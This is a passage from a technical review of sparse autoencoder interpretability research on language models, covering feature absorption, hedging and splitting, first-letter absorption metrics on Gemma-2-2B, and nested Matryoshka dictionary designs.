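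The hedging degree was much higher in narrow SAEs, particularly those with 4,096 latents or fewer, and it fell with width but never reached zero. The small value in the widest SAEs is hard to interpret, because a comparison with random directions could show some hedging where there is none. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and both the new latents and ordinary training noise probably favour those directions. The steep fall with width is better evidence of hedging, and it's what the toy model predicts.

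One example shows why hedging doesn't identify is-a relations. Chanin and colleagues added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents, and the new latent learned to fire on references to CSS files, which control how a web page looks. The old latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction tracks "rel", an HTML attribute used in links to such files. They read this as a hierarchy because CSS files are one of several things that "rel" can link to, but a CSS file isn't a kind of "rel" attribute, and the two occur together as dogs and leashes do.

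### How splitting differs

In feature splitting, several narrow latents replace a broad one as the SAE grows. A small SAE might have one latent for animals, while a larger one has separate latents for dogs, cats and other animals. In an SAE for the first layer of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens that start with a capital L and another for tokens that start with a lowercase l, but none for both. They don't think this is necessarily a problem, because the two latents are easy to find and together cover the concept.

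To detect a split, they trained a classifier on the best single latent for a concept, then on the best two, three and so on. An added latent counts as part of a split if it raises the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. For the letter L, the second latent raised it by about 0.08. An absorbing latent adds much less because it covers only a small exception, such as one word.

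| | Absorption | Hedging | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The animal latent | Stays silent on dogs | Fires on all animals, more strongly on dogs and cats | Gives way to several narrower latents |
| Main cause | Sparsity | Reconstruction error with too few latents | Sparsity with more latents |
| Effect of a wider SAE | Usually worse | Better | More splitting |
| Relation between the concepts | Child (almost) always with parent | Any correlation | Broad concept with subtypes |

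There is no sharp boundary between absorption and splitting. If a dog latent takes over the dog tokens, the animal latent keeps 800 of its 1,000 tokens. If a cat latent also takes over the cat tokens, the animal latent keeps 500. Once every kind of animal has its own latent, the parent has no tokens left and the split is complete. The intermediate stages are worse for a reader because the remaining latent still looks like an animal latent.

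The table also shows that no choice of width solves the problem, because a narrow SAE hedges and a wide one absorbs or splits features. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues describe high-level features in wide SAEs as missing or warped, and they propose training nested dictionaries of several sizes together.

### Do trained autoencoders reach these solutions?

The derivations identify the solution with the lowest loss, but training may not reach it. In the four-feature toy model, training did reach the absorbed solution. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also reports a mostly positive result, on a related question. It uses "absorption" for nearly the opposite outcome, in which a single parent latent replaces the children's latents. In its data, several children of one parent are active at once, and each adds the parent's direction plus a refinement of length $\alpha$.

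With $k$ active children and a penalty of $\lambda$ for each latent that fires, using $k$ child latents costs $\lambda k$ and leaves no error. Using the parent latent alone costs $\lambda + \alpha^2 k$, because all the refinements are missing. The parent alone is therefore cheaper when

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With $k = 1$, the parent latent alone never gives a lower loss, so a token about one dog is always better represented by the dog latent that includes the animal part. Zhang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on such data in 16 settings, and in 12 of them the switch from children to parent came within one step of the predicted budget. In the other four, where each family had 16 children, the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for the refinements. A clean hierarchy needs this arrangement, which makes sense when many siblings are active together because one parent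 latent then serves all of them.

A larger experiment, reported in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026), had a very different result. It followed a design from Lionel Levine's research agenda on when an SAE recovers nested features and when it merges them. Theory predicts merging, since Levine proves that the best dictionary for two nested features has one vector for the parent and one for parent and child together, which is the absorbed solution again.

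The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, so the directions had to overlap. Each feature occurred on 1 input in 32, so about eight were active per input, with strengths between 1 and 2. Plascencia grouped the features into 128 pairs and made a chosen share of the pairs nested, so that the child could occur only with its parent. The SAEs were plain ones with ReLU, an L1 penalty, and 256 or 512 latents. Plascencia trained 20 SAEs from different random starts for each of ten combinations of nesting, penalty and size, for 200 in total.

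A run counted as fully recovering the features if each had its own latent with a cosine of at least 0.95. A latent counted as merging two features if it lay within 0.05 of some combination of them and had a cosine of at most 0.90 with each. None of the 200 runs fully recovered the features or contained a merged latent, but the SAEs still reconstructed the activations almost perfectly. Plascencia calls this outcome the diffuse phase.

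In the diffuse phase, most latents don't correspond to features. The best-matching latent for a typical feature had a cosine between 0.47 and 0.73 with it, depending on the setting. Random latents would reach about 0.35 in 64 dimensions, so the low end of that range is not far above chance. The codes were also 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones. With half of the pairs nested, an input contained about 6 features, but the SAEs with 256 latents used 75 to 122 latents to represent it. This helps explain the good reconstructions, since an SAE that combines more latents than there are dimensions can rebuild almost any input without finding the right directions.

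Changing the share of nested pairs from none to all had little effect. Nesting a pair also makes its child much rarer, from 1 input in 32 to 1 in 1,024, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of nesting from that of rarity. Doubling the number of latents to 512 helped more, but still only 3.6% of the features had a matching latent.

A fault in the training doesn't seem to explain the distortion. When Plascencia doubled the number of updates in the best setting with 256 latents, the typical best cosine only rose from 0.727 to 0.729. The original design computes each update from the whole dataset, which is unusual, so Plascencia also tried ordinary minibatch training, in which each update uses a random sample. It reached the same result about 64 times faster. That made it practical to run all 165 combinations in the design, 20 times each. These 3,300 runs again produced no full recovery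 and no merging, although a third of them used only 128 latents and so couldn't have recovered 256 features.

### Why the experiments disagree

Plascencia suggests several reasons for the difference from smaller studies, including the strict thresholds. These thresholds hide some of the faults described above. For features at right angles, a parent latent that hedges by 13 degrees has a cosine of 0.97 with the parent, so it would count as a recovered feature. A dog latent with $\delta = 0.4$ would count neither as recovered nor as merged. But the thresholds can't explain typical cosines of 0.5 to 0.7, which would fail any reasonable test of recovery.

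The number of active features is a more promising explanation. The four-feature toy model had an average of 0.4 active features per input and no overlap between directions, while Plascencia's had about eight and a lot of overlap. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that an SAE's best solution recovers all the features when they are so sparse that more than one is almost never active at once. When more are active, overlapping features can partly cancel. In one of the paper's examples, two features with strengths 1.0 and 0.8 point in opposite directions, and the SAE recovers them as 0.2 and 0. The proof assumes independent features and leaves out the L1 penalty, so it supports the explanation but doesn't cover Plascencia's case.

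The type of SAE matters too. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used an even more crowded space, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, 20 of them active at a time and no hierarchy. When all the features were equally frequent, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, a thresholded design called JumpReLU and a nested design recovered almost none, even though they had the right number of latents and the right L0. With more realistic frequencies, in which a few features are common and most are rare, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common features. Recovery is therefore possible even with this many active features, and an SAE can miss most features even when there is no hierarchy. Korznikov and colleagues didn't include the plain L1 design in this test, so we don't know whether a TopK SAE would avoid the diffuse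 phase on Plascencia's data.

The proof that merging is optimal assumes exact sparse coding, in which an algorithm searches for the best activations for each input. An SAE's encoder instead computes activations in one step, with a single matrix and a ReLU. Nobody has worked out the best solution for an SAE with 256 overlapping features, so Plascencia doesn't conclude that training missed it.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial data closer to a language model's activations, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About two thirds of the features belong to trees in which a child can occur only with its parent, and siblings, such as "dog" and "bird", never occur together. They recommend SAEs with only 4,096 latents because real SAEs probably also have fewer latents than there are concepts. This makes hedging almost unavoidable. None of the five SAE designs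 they tested recovered the features perfectly, even though the data were built to satisfy the linear representation hypothesis.

Absorption and hedging distort latents that otherwise match concepts, so neither can occur where the latents match no concept. Some latents in SAEs trained on language models do follow recognisable concepts, and Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every such SAE they tested. The diffuse phase therefore can't describe every concept in those SAEs, but it could still describe the rarer ones, which would include many of the children in a hierarchy.

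## How common is absorption in trained autoencoders, and does it follow is-a relations?

To measure absorption in a trained SAE, researchers need a parent concept whose instances they can list without mistakes. "Animal" is a poor choice because a token such as "jaguar" or "seal" may refer to something else. Chanin and colleagues used spelling instead. A token's first letter is unambiguous, every token for the word "short" starts with S, and language models can usually name a word's first letter. "Starts with S" can therefore serve as the parent concept, like "animal", and "short" as the child, like "dog".

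### The "starts with S" latent

The main experiment used Gemma-2-2B and Gemma Scope, a large public set of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on that model's activations. Each prompt listed a few words with their first letters, then gave a new word and left the model to supply its first letter. The researchers recorded the activation at the new word's token. They trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens and kept the rest for testing. The probe for S gives a direction in the activations that represents "starts with S".

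They then looked for the latent whose encoder vector has the highest cosine similarity with that direction. For most letters, one or two latents clearly stood out, but no SAE's letter latents classified tokens as well as the probes did. Letter latents in SAEs with a low L0 gave few false positives but missed many tokens, while those in SAEs with a high L0 caught more tokens but gave more false positives.

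In one layer 3 SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a "starts with S" latent and has an F1 score of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", although the probe classifies that token correctly and the model can spell it. Instead, latent 1085 fires, as it does on "SHORT" and other variants of the word. Its decoder vector has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

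To test whether the model uses the S direction in latent 1085, Chanin and colleagues set each latent to zero in turn and measured how far the model's score for the letter S fell relative to the average of the other letters. Latent 1085 had an effect of more than 6, and every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. When they removed the probe direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. For this token, the model gets the first letter from a latent that appears to represent only the word "short".

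### The absorption rate

To turn this into a number, Chanin and colleagues first find a letter's main latents. There may be several, for example if the letter has split into capital and lowercase. They collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires. For each of these tokens, or for a sample of 200 if there are more, they estimate the effect of switching off every other latent. A token counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect leads the next one by at least 1.0 and has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe direction. The absorption rate is then

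$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed tokens}}{\text{tokens with the letter that the probe classifies correctly}}.$$

In the running example, suppose a probe finds all 1,000 animal tokens and the dog latent has fully absorbed the animal direction. The animal latent does not fire on the 200 dog tokens, so the absorption rate is 20%.

The measured rate rose as the SAEs got wider and as L0 fell, which fits the toy models. It varied widely between letters, so an average can hide a letter latent that works well or one that hardly works. The researchers also found absorption in SAEs they trained on two other small language models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

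The count is deliberately conservative. It leaves out tokens on which the main latent still fires faintly or several latents share the absorbed direction. It also can't be used beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by about layer 18 the model has copied the letter to the position where it will give its answer, and changing the original token's activation no longer affects the output. The researchers expect any threshold between 0.5 and 3.0 for the required lead to work as well as 1.0.

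### The SAEBench version

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) adapted the test for *SAEBench*, a benchmark of eight measures that they ran on more than 200 SAEs. They wanted a score that works at every layer. They also wanted it to include partial absorption and absorption by several latents at once, because they had seen the original metric miss cases of both.

Their version doesn't rely on switching latents off. It looks for latents that supply the probe direction in place of the main ones, an approach that Chanin and colleagues had outlined as an alternative. For an activation $x$, a probe direction $p$, and a latent with activation $z_i$ and decoder vector $d_i$, the latent's share of the direction is

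$$\frac{z_i \,(d_i \cdot p)}{x \cdot p}.$$

In the earlier two-latent model of absorption, the dog latent's share of the animal direction is $\delta$ and the animal latent's share is $1-\delta$. At $\delta = 0.5$ the original metric finds no absorption because the animal latent still fires, but the shares show that half of the animal direction comes from the dog latent. The benchmark reports both kinds of result. *AdaptiveK* (2025), which uses the benchmark to compare SAEs, describes an absorption fraction for each token and a full absorption rate for each letter.

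The drawback of this change is that the score no longer shows whether the model uses the absorbed direction. Chanin and colleagues don't consider either version better in all cases. Counting partial absorption better measures how much absorption an SAE contains, whereas requiring that the main latent not fire measures how often that latent fails as a classifier. Someone who monitors a model by checking whether the animal latent fires would care more about the second measure.

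### How the rate depends on sparsity and width

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the test on 36 of the SAEBench SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They used SAEBench's thresholds, which require a stand-in latent to have a cosine of at least 0.025 with the probe direction and to supply at least 40% of that direction. In TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 20 to 40, the absorption rate averaged over the 26 letters was 22–32%. In every TopK SAE with an L0 of 160 or more, it was at most 2.4%.

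Absorption rates in the plain ReLU SAEs never exceeded 7.8%, but a low rate doesn't mean that an SAE has an intact parent latent. In those with an L0 below about 50, the main latents fired on only 9–70% of a letter's tokens, and no other latent took over the tokens they missed. These SAEs had no proper letter latent from which anything could be absorbed.

A higher L0 doesn't solve the problem either, as three of the TopK SAEs with 65,000 latents show. In this table, a letter's parent latent is the one best aligned with its probe, and a child latent is any other latent with at least half of its tokens in that letter:

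| | L0 = 40 | L0 = 160 | L0 = 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the parent fires when a child does | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Share of the parent's tokens that have the right letter | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Number of letters on which the parent fires at least half the time | 0.3 | 1.0 | 8.9 |
| F1 score of the parent for its letter | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

At an L0 of 40, the parent latent is fairly specific but misses many of the tokens its children fire on. At 640, it fires on nearly all of its children's tokens because it fires on so much else, including most tokens of several other letters. The middle setting has little absorption and good coverage, but more than half of the tokens the parent fires on start with another letter. By activation coverage alone, the SAE with an L0 of 640 would appear to have the best hierarchy of the three.

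The TopK rule explains many of the silent parents. At an L0 of 20, in 85–96% of cases where a child fired and its parent didn't, the parent's encoder had still produced a positive number. The TopK step set that number to zero because other latents had larger ones. In these cases the encoder does detect the letter, and the information is lost only at the TopK step.

The effect of width may also depend on sparsity. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. In the smallest SAE, one latent fired on nearly all inputs starting with "a", including 96% of those starting with "ab". In the SAE with 2,048 latents, the closest match fired on only 24% of the "ab" inputs. A separate "ab" latent fired on 87% of them, and its decoder vector contained some of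 the "a" direction, as expected from absorption. But the widest SAEs again had a good latent for "a".

The wider SAEs also had a larger $k$, which rose from 32 to 128. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the same $k$ as the largest, the dip in the middle disappeared. They conclude that too strict a sparsity limit may be the main cause of feature splitting. Chanin and colleagues, by contrast, saw more absorption in wider SAEs for token activations. The two results may not conflict, since a wider SAE at the same L0 has more specific latents competing for the same number of active slots. But F1 can stay high even when recovery is incomplete. A parent latent that misses one child accounting for 5% of the parent's tokens, and makes no other mistakes, still scores about 0.97.

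### Are letters a good substitute for kinds?

Absorption requires one set of tokens to lie strictly inside another, as the tokens for "short" lie inside those that start with S. The explanation of absorption depends only on this inclusion and on the geometry of the directions, so it should apply to dogs and animals too. Karvonen and colleagues introduce absorption with the example of pigs and mammals, but their test covers only letters.

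There are two reasons for caution. First, prompting the model for a word's first letter probably makes it represent that letter more strongly than it would in ordinary text. Strength matters because dropping a strong parent direction without a replacement would cause a large reconstruction error. Nobody knows how the strength of "starts with D" in such a prompt compares with that of "animal" in a story about a dog. Second, words with the same meaning can start with different letters. A latent for the concept of home, for example, may respond to "home", "hogar" and "zuhause".

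Some newer experiments go beyond spelling. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) extended the absorption test to families of concepts in GPT-2. Its SAE design absorbed less than ordinary SAEs with a matched budget, so the ordinary ones evidently absorb in those families too. Peng and colleagues also tested cities and biological species. Species names have true is-a relations, and average F1 at every level of that hierarchy was highest in one of the two widest SAEs. This is encouraging for recovering is-a relations from embedding models, but it's less informative about absorption because the average doesn't show which children a parent latent misses.

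Zhang, Lin and colleagues compared word lists such as weekdays and months with broader groups such as time. They represented each list or group by the smallest latent that fires on at least 70% of its tokens. If an SAE kept the hierarchy, the weekday latent's tokens would lie inside the time latent's. This happened in 12% of cases. In 60%, neither latent's tokens lay inside the other's, compared with 13% when they replaced the list with random words from the same group. So the problem extends beyond letters. But the test doesn't check whether the weekday latents absorbed the time direction, so absorption is only one possible cause.

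### Absorption without a parent and child

In the standard account, a child latent absorbs its parent's direction. Zhang, Lin and colleagues question this. They order latents by the tokens on which they fire. One latent lies below another if the second fires on at least 70% of the first one's tokens (an activation coverage of at least 0.7). If neither lies below the other, the two are incomparable.

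They then took every latent that replaced a letter's main latents on at least three test tokens. They found 7,067 of these absorbing latents, in 31 of the 36 SAEs. None lay below the parent latent it had replaced, and 99.99% were incomparable with it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues conclude that absorption is an overlap between two concepts, neither of which contains the other.

The count of zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because absorption itself destroys the ordering. For dog to lie below animal, the animal latent would have to fire on at least 140 of the 200 dog tokens, but after full absorption it fires on none. The two latents are then incomparable, even though every dog is an animal. The standard account predicts the same result for any latent that absorbs on most of its tokens. The finding does show that no latent absorbed on a few tokens while its parent kept firing on 70% of the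 rest.

Comparing the absorbing latents' tokens with the letter itself avoids this circularity, since a token's first letter doesn't depend on what any latent does. About half of the tokens that activated the absorbing latents didn't start with the letter in question. A true child of "starts with S", such as the concept of the word "short", would activate only on tokens that start with S.

In one TopK SAE with about 4,000 latents and an L0 of 40, the main S latent missed 682 test tokens that start with S. Other latents absorbed 486 of these, and one latent alone absorbed 306. That latent fires on 4,379 tokens, of which 56% start with S. The rest contain "st" elsewhere, as in "isStatic" and "RestController". The latent seems to represent the letters "st" anywhere in a token, which overlaps with "starts with S" on tokens like "stasis". Across the SAEs, latents for a letter also tended to fire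 on tokens with that letter in second place, so "S near the start" describes the main S latent better than "starts with S".

This is good evidence that absorption doesn't require a parent-child relation, and it extends the toy result in which a child that sometimes appeared alone still absorbed part of its parent. It doesn't show that the same is true when the parent concept is based on meaning, as "animal" is. Many of the absorbing latents respond to a word and its translations, such as "love", "Liebe" and "amor", which don't all start with the same letter. A translation of "dog" still means an animal, so more of the absorbing latents might be true children if the parent were based on meaning. The count also treats faint firing like strong firing, so a latent that fires strongly on one word and faintly on many unrelated tokens would look as if it weren't a child of the letter.

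Many of the parent latents' misses have causes other than absorption. Zhang, Lin and colleagues represented each letter by the smallest latent covering at least 70% of it, and found that other latents had absorbed only 19% of the tokens it missed. For example, the parent latent missed 84 Indonesian verbs starting with "ber-" that the probe classified correctly, but only one of them met the test for absorption. The model seems to encode the first letter of these words weakly. If an animal latent didn't fire on an obscure species, we would have to rule out weak encoding before attributing the miss to absorption by the species' own latent.

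The ordering picks up some is-a relations when the broader latent is specific enough. Zhang, Lin and colleagues paired latents with the smallest latent above them and had a language model write a rule for each. They checked on new tokens whether the broader rule accepted the narrower latent's tokens, and whether the narrower rule rejected the broader latent's other tokens. When the broader latent fired on less than 1% of tokens, 70% of the 40 pairs they tested passed. For instance, latents for Reuters and CNN lay under one for news media. When the broader latent fired on more than 10% of tokens, only 3% passed. Of the latents that lay below another one, 87% had such a broad latent above them, so most inclusions between latents don't correspond to is-a relations.

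### WordNet families and the reverse kind of absorption

WordNet allows a more direct test because its noun hierarchy consists of is-a relations. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues used it in *HiPACE*. By "absorption" they mean the reverse event mentioned earlier with their toy model, in which apple, banana and pear, for example, lose their separate latents and only the one for fruit remains. They distinguish this from the parent latents that fail to fire, which Chanin and colleagues measured, and state that their theorem doesn't predict those failures.

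According to their theorem, the parent latent alone gives a lower loss than $k$ active child latents when the penalty $\lambda$ for each firing latent exceeds $\alpha^2 k/(k-1)$, where $\alpha$ is the length of the children's refinements. With $\alpha = 1$, the threshold is 2 for two active children and about 1.33 for four. At a penalty of 1.5, two children give a loss of 3 as separate latents and 3.5 as one parent (1.5 for the latent and 2 for the missing refinements), so the SAE should keep them separate. Four children give a loss of 6 as separate latents and 5.5 as one parent, so they should collapse into the parent.

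With one active child there is no threshold, because using the parent latent alone never gives a lower loss. Having one active child is the usual case for mutually exclusive kinds, such as dogs and cats. Several children can be active when a sentence lists several animals, or when kinds overlap, as when a dog is both a canine and a pet. The toy model adds the parent direction once for each active child. That is plausible for a list of three fruits but not for overlapping kinds, because the model would add the animal direction twice for a pet dog and only once for a wild horse.

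To check the formula, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues generated artificial activations in 30 settings and calculated both costs for each sample. They counted only samples with at least two active children. The penalty at which the parent had the lower cost for half of these samples was always within 15% of the prediction, with a median error of 2.6%. This confirms that a single typical $k$ can stand in for a mixture of values. But the check mostly tests arithmetic, because it compares the same two costs that define the threshold. The trained SAEs described earlier, which matched the prediction in 12 of 16 settings, are a better test.

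They tested the prediction on a real model using SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small open language model, and families of WordNet nouns. They predicted in advance that families with a higher threshold would collapse less often, and their preregistered criteria required a correlation of −0.6 or lower between the threshold and their measure of collapse. In the 50 families that passed their filters, the correlation was +0.41. A second test on the larger Pythia-410m also failed, with a correlation of +0.49. They traced much of the problem to family size, because a latent is more likely to rank first by chance in a small family.

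They then developed a new measure on the same 50 families: the similarity between the parent's direction and the SAE's decoder vectors, minus the average similarity for the children. With family size controlled for, its correlation with the predicted threshold was −0.681 at layer 6 and −0.933 at layer 11. They fixed the whole procedure before looking at new families, where the correlations were −0.605 at layer 6 (75 families) and −0.914 at layer 11 (41 families).

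They also replaced each family's true children with children from other families. At both layers, the true families gave a stronger result than the shuffled ones ($p = 0.002$, the lowest value possible with 500 random draws). However, layer 11 needed a different way of computing the parent direction, and the version that worked at layer 6 did not do significantly better there than shuffled families ($p = 0.108$). The shuffled families also weren't matched for word frequency or similarity of wording, so the control rules out the possibility that any arbitrary group of words would give the same result, but not that words related in some way other than is-a would.

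The correlations are a weak test of the theorem. For real families, the researchers replaced $k$, the number of children active at once, with the total number of children in the family. Once they controlled for family size, the threshold varied mainly with $\alpha^2$, which measures how much the children differ from one another. The correlations therefore seem to show that decoder vectors match the parent's direction better, relative to the children's, in families whose members are more alike. This is a real regularity in the SAEs, but many explanations would predict it. The prompts in the original test also presented one child at a time, and the theorem has no threshold in that case.

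Zhang, Yuan and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect the model. Adding a parent's direction to the activations at layer 6 raised the parent category's score by a median of 0.0523, and adding a child's direction raised it by the same amount. Random directions had almost no effect. The model evidently responds to the family as a whole, but this test can't distinguish an animal direction from a dog direction that already contains the animal part.

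## Do nested and sequential dictionaries keep parents intact?

Several SAE designs aim to prevent absorption without anyone specifying the concept hierarchy. Matryoshka SAEs, which train small dictionaries inside larger ones, greatly reduce absorption in the spelling test but introduce some hedging. Matching-pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time. They recover a small artificial hierarchy very well, but on a language model they show more absorption than an ordinary SAE.

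### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, named their design after Russian nesting dolls. They number the latents and choose several cut-off points $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, the last of which is the size of the whole dictionary. The first $m_1$ latents have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then the first $m_2$, and so on. Training minimises the sum of the errors:

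$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \{m_1,\dots,m_n\}} \Big\lVert x - \Big(b + \sum_{i \le m} z_i d_i\Big)\Big\rVert_2^2$$

An auxiliary term also revives latents that have stopped firing. The encoder runs only once, so a latent has the same activation $z_i$ in every reconstruction that includes it.

Suppose the animal latent is among the first $m_1$ latents and the dog latent comes later. In the two-latent model of absorption, the animal latent fires at $1-\delta$ on a dog token, and the dog latent supplies the missing part of the animal direction. The small dictionary has no dog latent, so its error on a dog token is

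$$\lVert (f_1 + f_2) - (1-\delta) f_1 \rVert^2 = 1 + \delta^2.$$

Full absorption therefore doubles this error from 1 to 2. In an ordinary SAE, the gap causes no error at all.

This protection requires the parent latent to come before the child latent, with a cut-off between them. If both come before $m_1$, or both lie between the same two cut-offs, every reconstruction includes both or neither, and absorption lowers the loss just as it does in an ordinary SAE. The order matters too. Early places tend to go to the latents that remove the most error, which favours common, strongly represented concepts. "Mammal" is at least as common as "dog", but if a model represents it only weakly, the dog latent could come first and absorb the mammal direction.

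Bussmann and colleagues first tested the design on artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree, in which a child could occur only with its parent. Each SAE had 20 latents, enough for every feature, and an average input contained about 1.2 features. When child latents fired, their parent latents stayed active in the Matryoshka SAE but not in the ordinary SAE. The Matryoshka SAE's decoder vectors also matched the true directions with only small overlaps. The researchers drew new cut-offs at random for each training batch, so no pair of latents stayed in the same group throughout.

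The same pattern appeared in a small language model trained on children's stories. The earlier example of the name Lily comes from this model. A latent for female words fired on "Lily" in an SAE with 300 latents but not in one with 1,000. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for Lily and Sue and still kept a broad female latent with no such gaps.

The main test used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and 65,536 latents, with fixed cut-offs at 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. At an L0 of 40, the first-letter test gave these results:

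| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The slightly worse reconstruction is expected, since absorption and splitting let a dictionary reconstruct more with fewer active latents. Training also took about 50% longer.

The decoder vectors give some further evidence, because dog and cat latents that have both absorbed the animal direction share it. To measure such overlap, Bussmann and colleagues trained a second, smaller SAE on the decoder vectors. In dictionaries of 36,864 latents, it explained 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK decoder vectors but only 42% in the Matryoshka ones. Three nested dictionaries gave more absorption than five, as one would expect if fewer cut-offs separate fewer parents from their children. Ten gave slightly less than five, but the reconstructions worked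 considerably worse when fed back into the language model.

The rate of 0.05 doesn't hold for every Matryoshka SAE. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a full absorption score of 0.25 on SAEBench for the one it uses as a comparison, with about two latents per letter. That comparison doesn't include an ordinary SAE, so it doesn't show how much the nesting helped. All these figures are for first letters, not categories such as "animal".

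A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents from broad to narrow but doesn't record which latent belongs under which. To draw trees, Bussmann and colleagues compared the latents' activations in a separate step. When a latent had several possible parents, they kept only the most similar one, so "dog" would appear under "canine" or "domestic animal", but not both. Even so, the design has spread to Gemma Scope 2, whose SAEs all include a Matryoshka loss. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses these SAEs to study the Gemma 3 models.

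### Nesting the active latents instead

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, gave the name Matryoshka SAE to a different design. Their dictionary has no order. Instead, they apply the TopK step to each input several times, with $k$ set to successive powers of two, and add up the errors:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i \,\lVert x - \hat{x}_{k_i} \rVert_2^2$$

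Here $\hat{x}_{k_i}$ is the reconstruction from the $k_i$ most active latents, and $\alpha_i$ is a weight. The latents kept at a small $k$ are also kept at every larger $k$, and Zaigrajew and colleagues describe them as coarse, high-level concepts.

One reason to doubt this for is-a relations is that the latents kept at a small $k$ are the ones that fire most strongly on that particular input, and these needn't be the general ones. For example, the smallest $k$ might leave room for only one latent to represent a dog. If the dictionary has a clean animal latent and a clean latent for the refinement, dropping either leaves an error of 1, while a dog latent that has absorbed the animal direction leaves no error. The terms with a small $k$ therefore favour absorption, whereas the small dictionaries of Bussmann and colleagues discourage it.

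The design improves the balance between sparsity and reconstruction. On ImageNet photographs, the version with equal weights left 0.2% of the variance in CLIP's activations unexplained with 75% of the latents silent, compared with only 55% silent in a ReLU SAE with the same error. But absorption also makes codes sparser without harming reconstruction, so we can't tell from these numbers whether the parents are intact. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, likewise train a single SAE for use at several levels of sparsity.

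### Hedging in the small dictionaries

The smallest dictionary in Bussmann and colleagues' design is a narrow SAE, and narrow SAEs hedge. Chanin and colleagues therefore argue that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. The smallest dictionary in the Gemma test has 2,048 latents, which is well within the range where Chanin and colleagues measured the most hedging.

Hedging in the parent also distorts its children. Suppose the smallest dictionary has a single latent for all animals. Its best direction, as calculated earlier, is about $(1, 0.21, 0.35)$, where the second number is the dog refinement and the third is the cat refinement. On a dog token, $(1,1,0)$, this latent contributes about $(1.04, 0.22, 0.37)$. The dog latent has to supply the rest:

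$$(1,\,1,\,0) - (1.04,\,0.22,\,0.37) = (-0.04,\,0.78,\,-0.37)$$

On the dog token, the animal latent adds some "cat", which the dog latent must subtract. By the same calculation, the cat latent's vector is about $(-0.16, -0.24, 0.59)$, which has a negative "dog" component. Steering with this dog latent would push the model away from cats more than from horses.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* found this pattern in a trained SAE. The test data had 11 top-level concepts, three of which had three children each. A Matryoshka SAE kept parents and children apart, but its decoder vectors for siblings pointed partly away from each other.

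The larger dictionaries already limit the tilt. On a horse token the dog and cat latents are silent, so a tilted animal latent causes an error in the full reconstruction as well. Take the simpler case with only dogs and other animals, ignore sparsity, and give the small dictionary's loss a weight $\beta$ relative to the full dictionary's. The best angle between the animal latent and the true animal direction then satisfies

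$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{0.5\,\beta}{1+\beta}.$$

The angle is 13 degrees if only the small dictionary's loss counts, 7 degrees with equal weights and 3 degrees at $\beta = 0.25$.

Hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent's encoder vector, while absorption, which sparsity encourages, subtracts some. Chanin and colleagues reasoned that the right $\beta$ would make the two cancel. They tested this on a parent that was present on 25% of inputs, with three children that each appeared 15% of the time when the parent did, and gave the small dictionary one latent. When only the small dictionary's loss shaped the parent latent, its encoder vector contained positive amounts of all three children. With $\beta = 0$, which makes an ordinary SAE, the amounts were negative. At $\beta = 0.25$ they were close to zero, and the SAE recovered the features almost perfectly.

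They then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2b with five nested dictionaries of 128 to 32,768 latents. The largest dictionary's loss had a weight of 1, and each smaller dictionary's weight was the next larger one's times a fixed multiplier. A multiplier of about 0.75, which gives the smallest dictionary roughly a third of the largest one's weight, worked better on several tests than an ordinary SAE or an equally weighted Matryoshka SAE. It reduced splitting and made it easier to detect concepts from a few latents and to remove one concept without disturbing others, while absorption stayed low. But a second test of concept removal, which should measure much the same thing, gave better scores at higher multipliers, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why.

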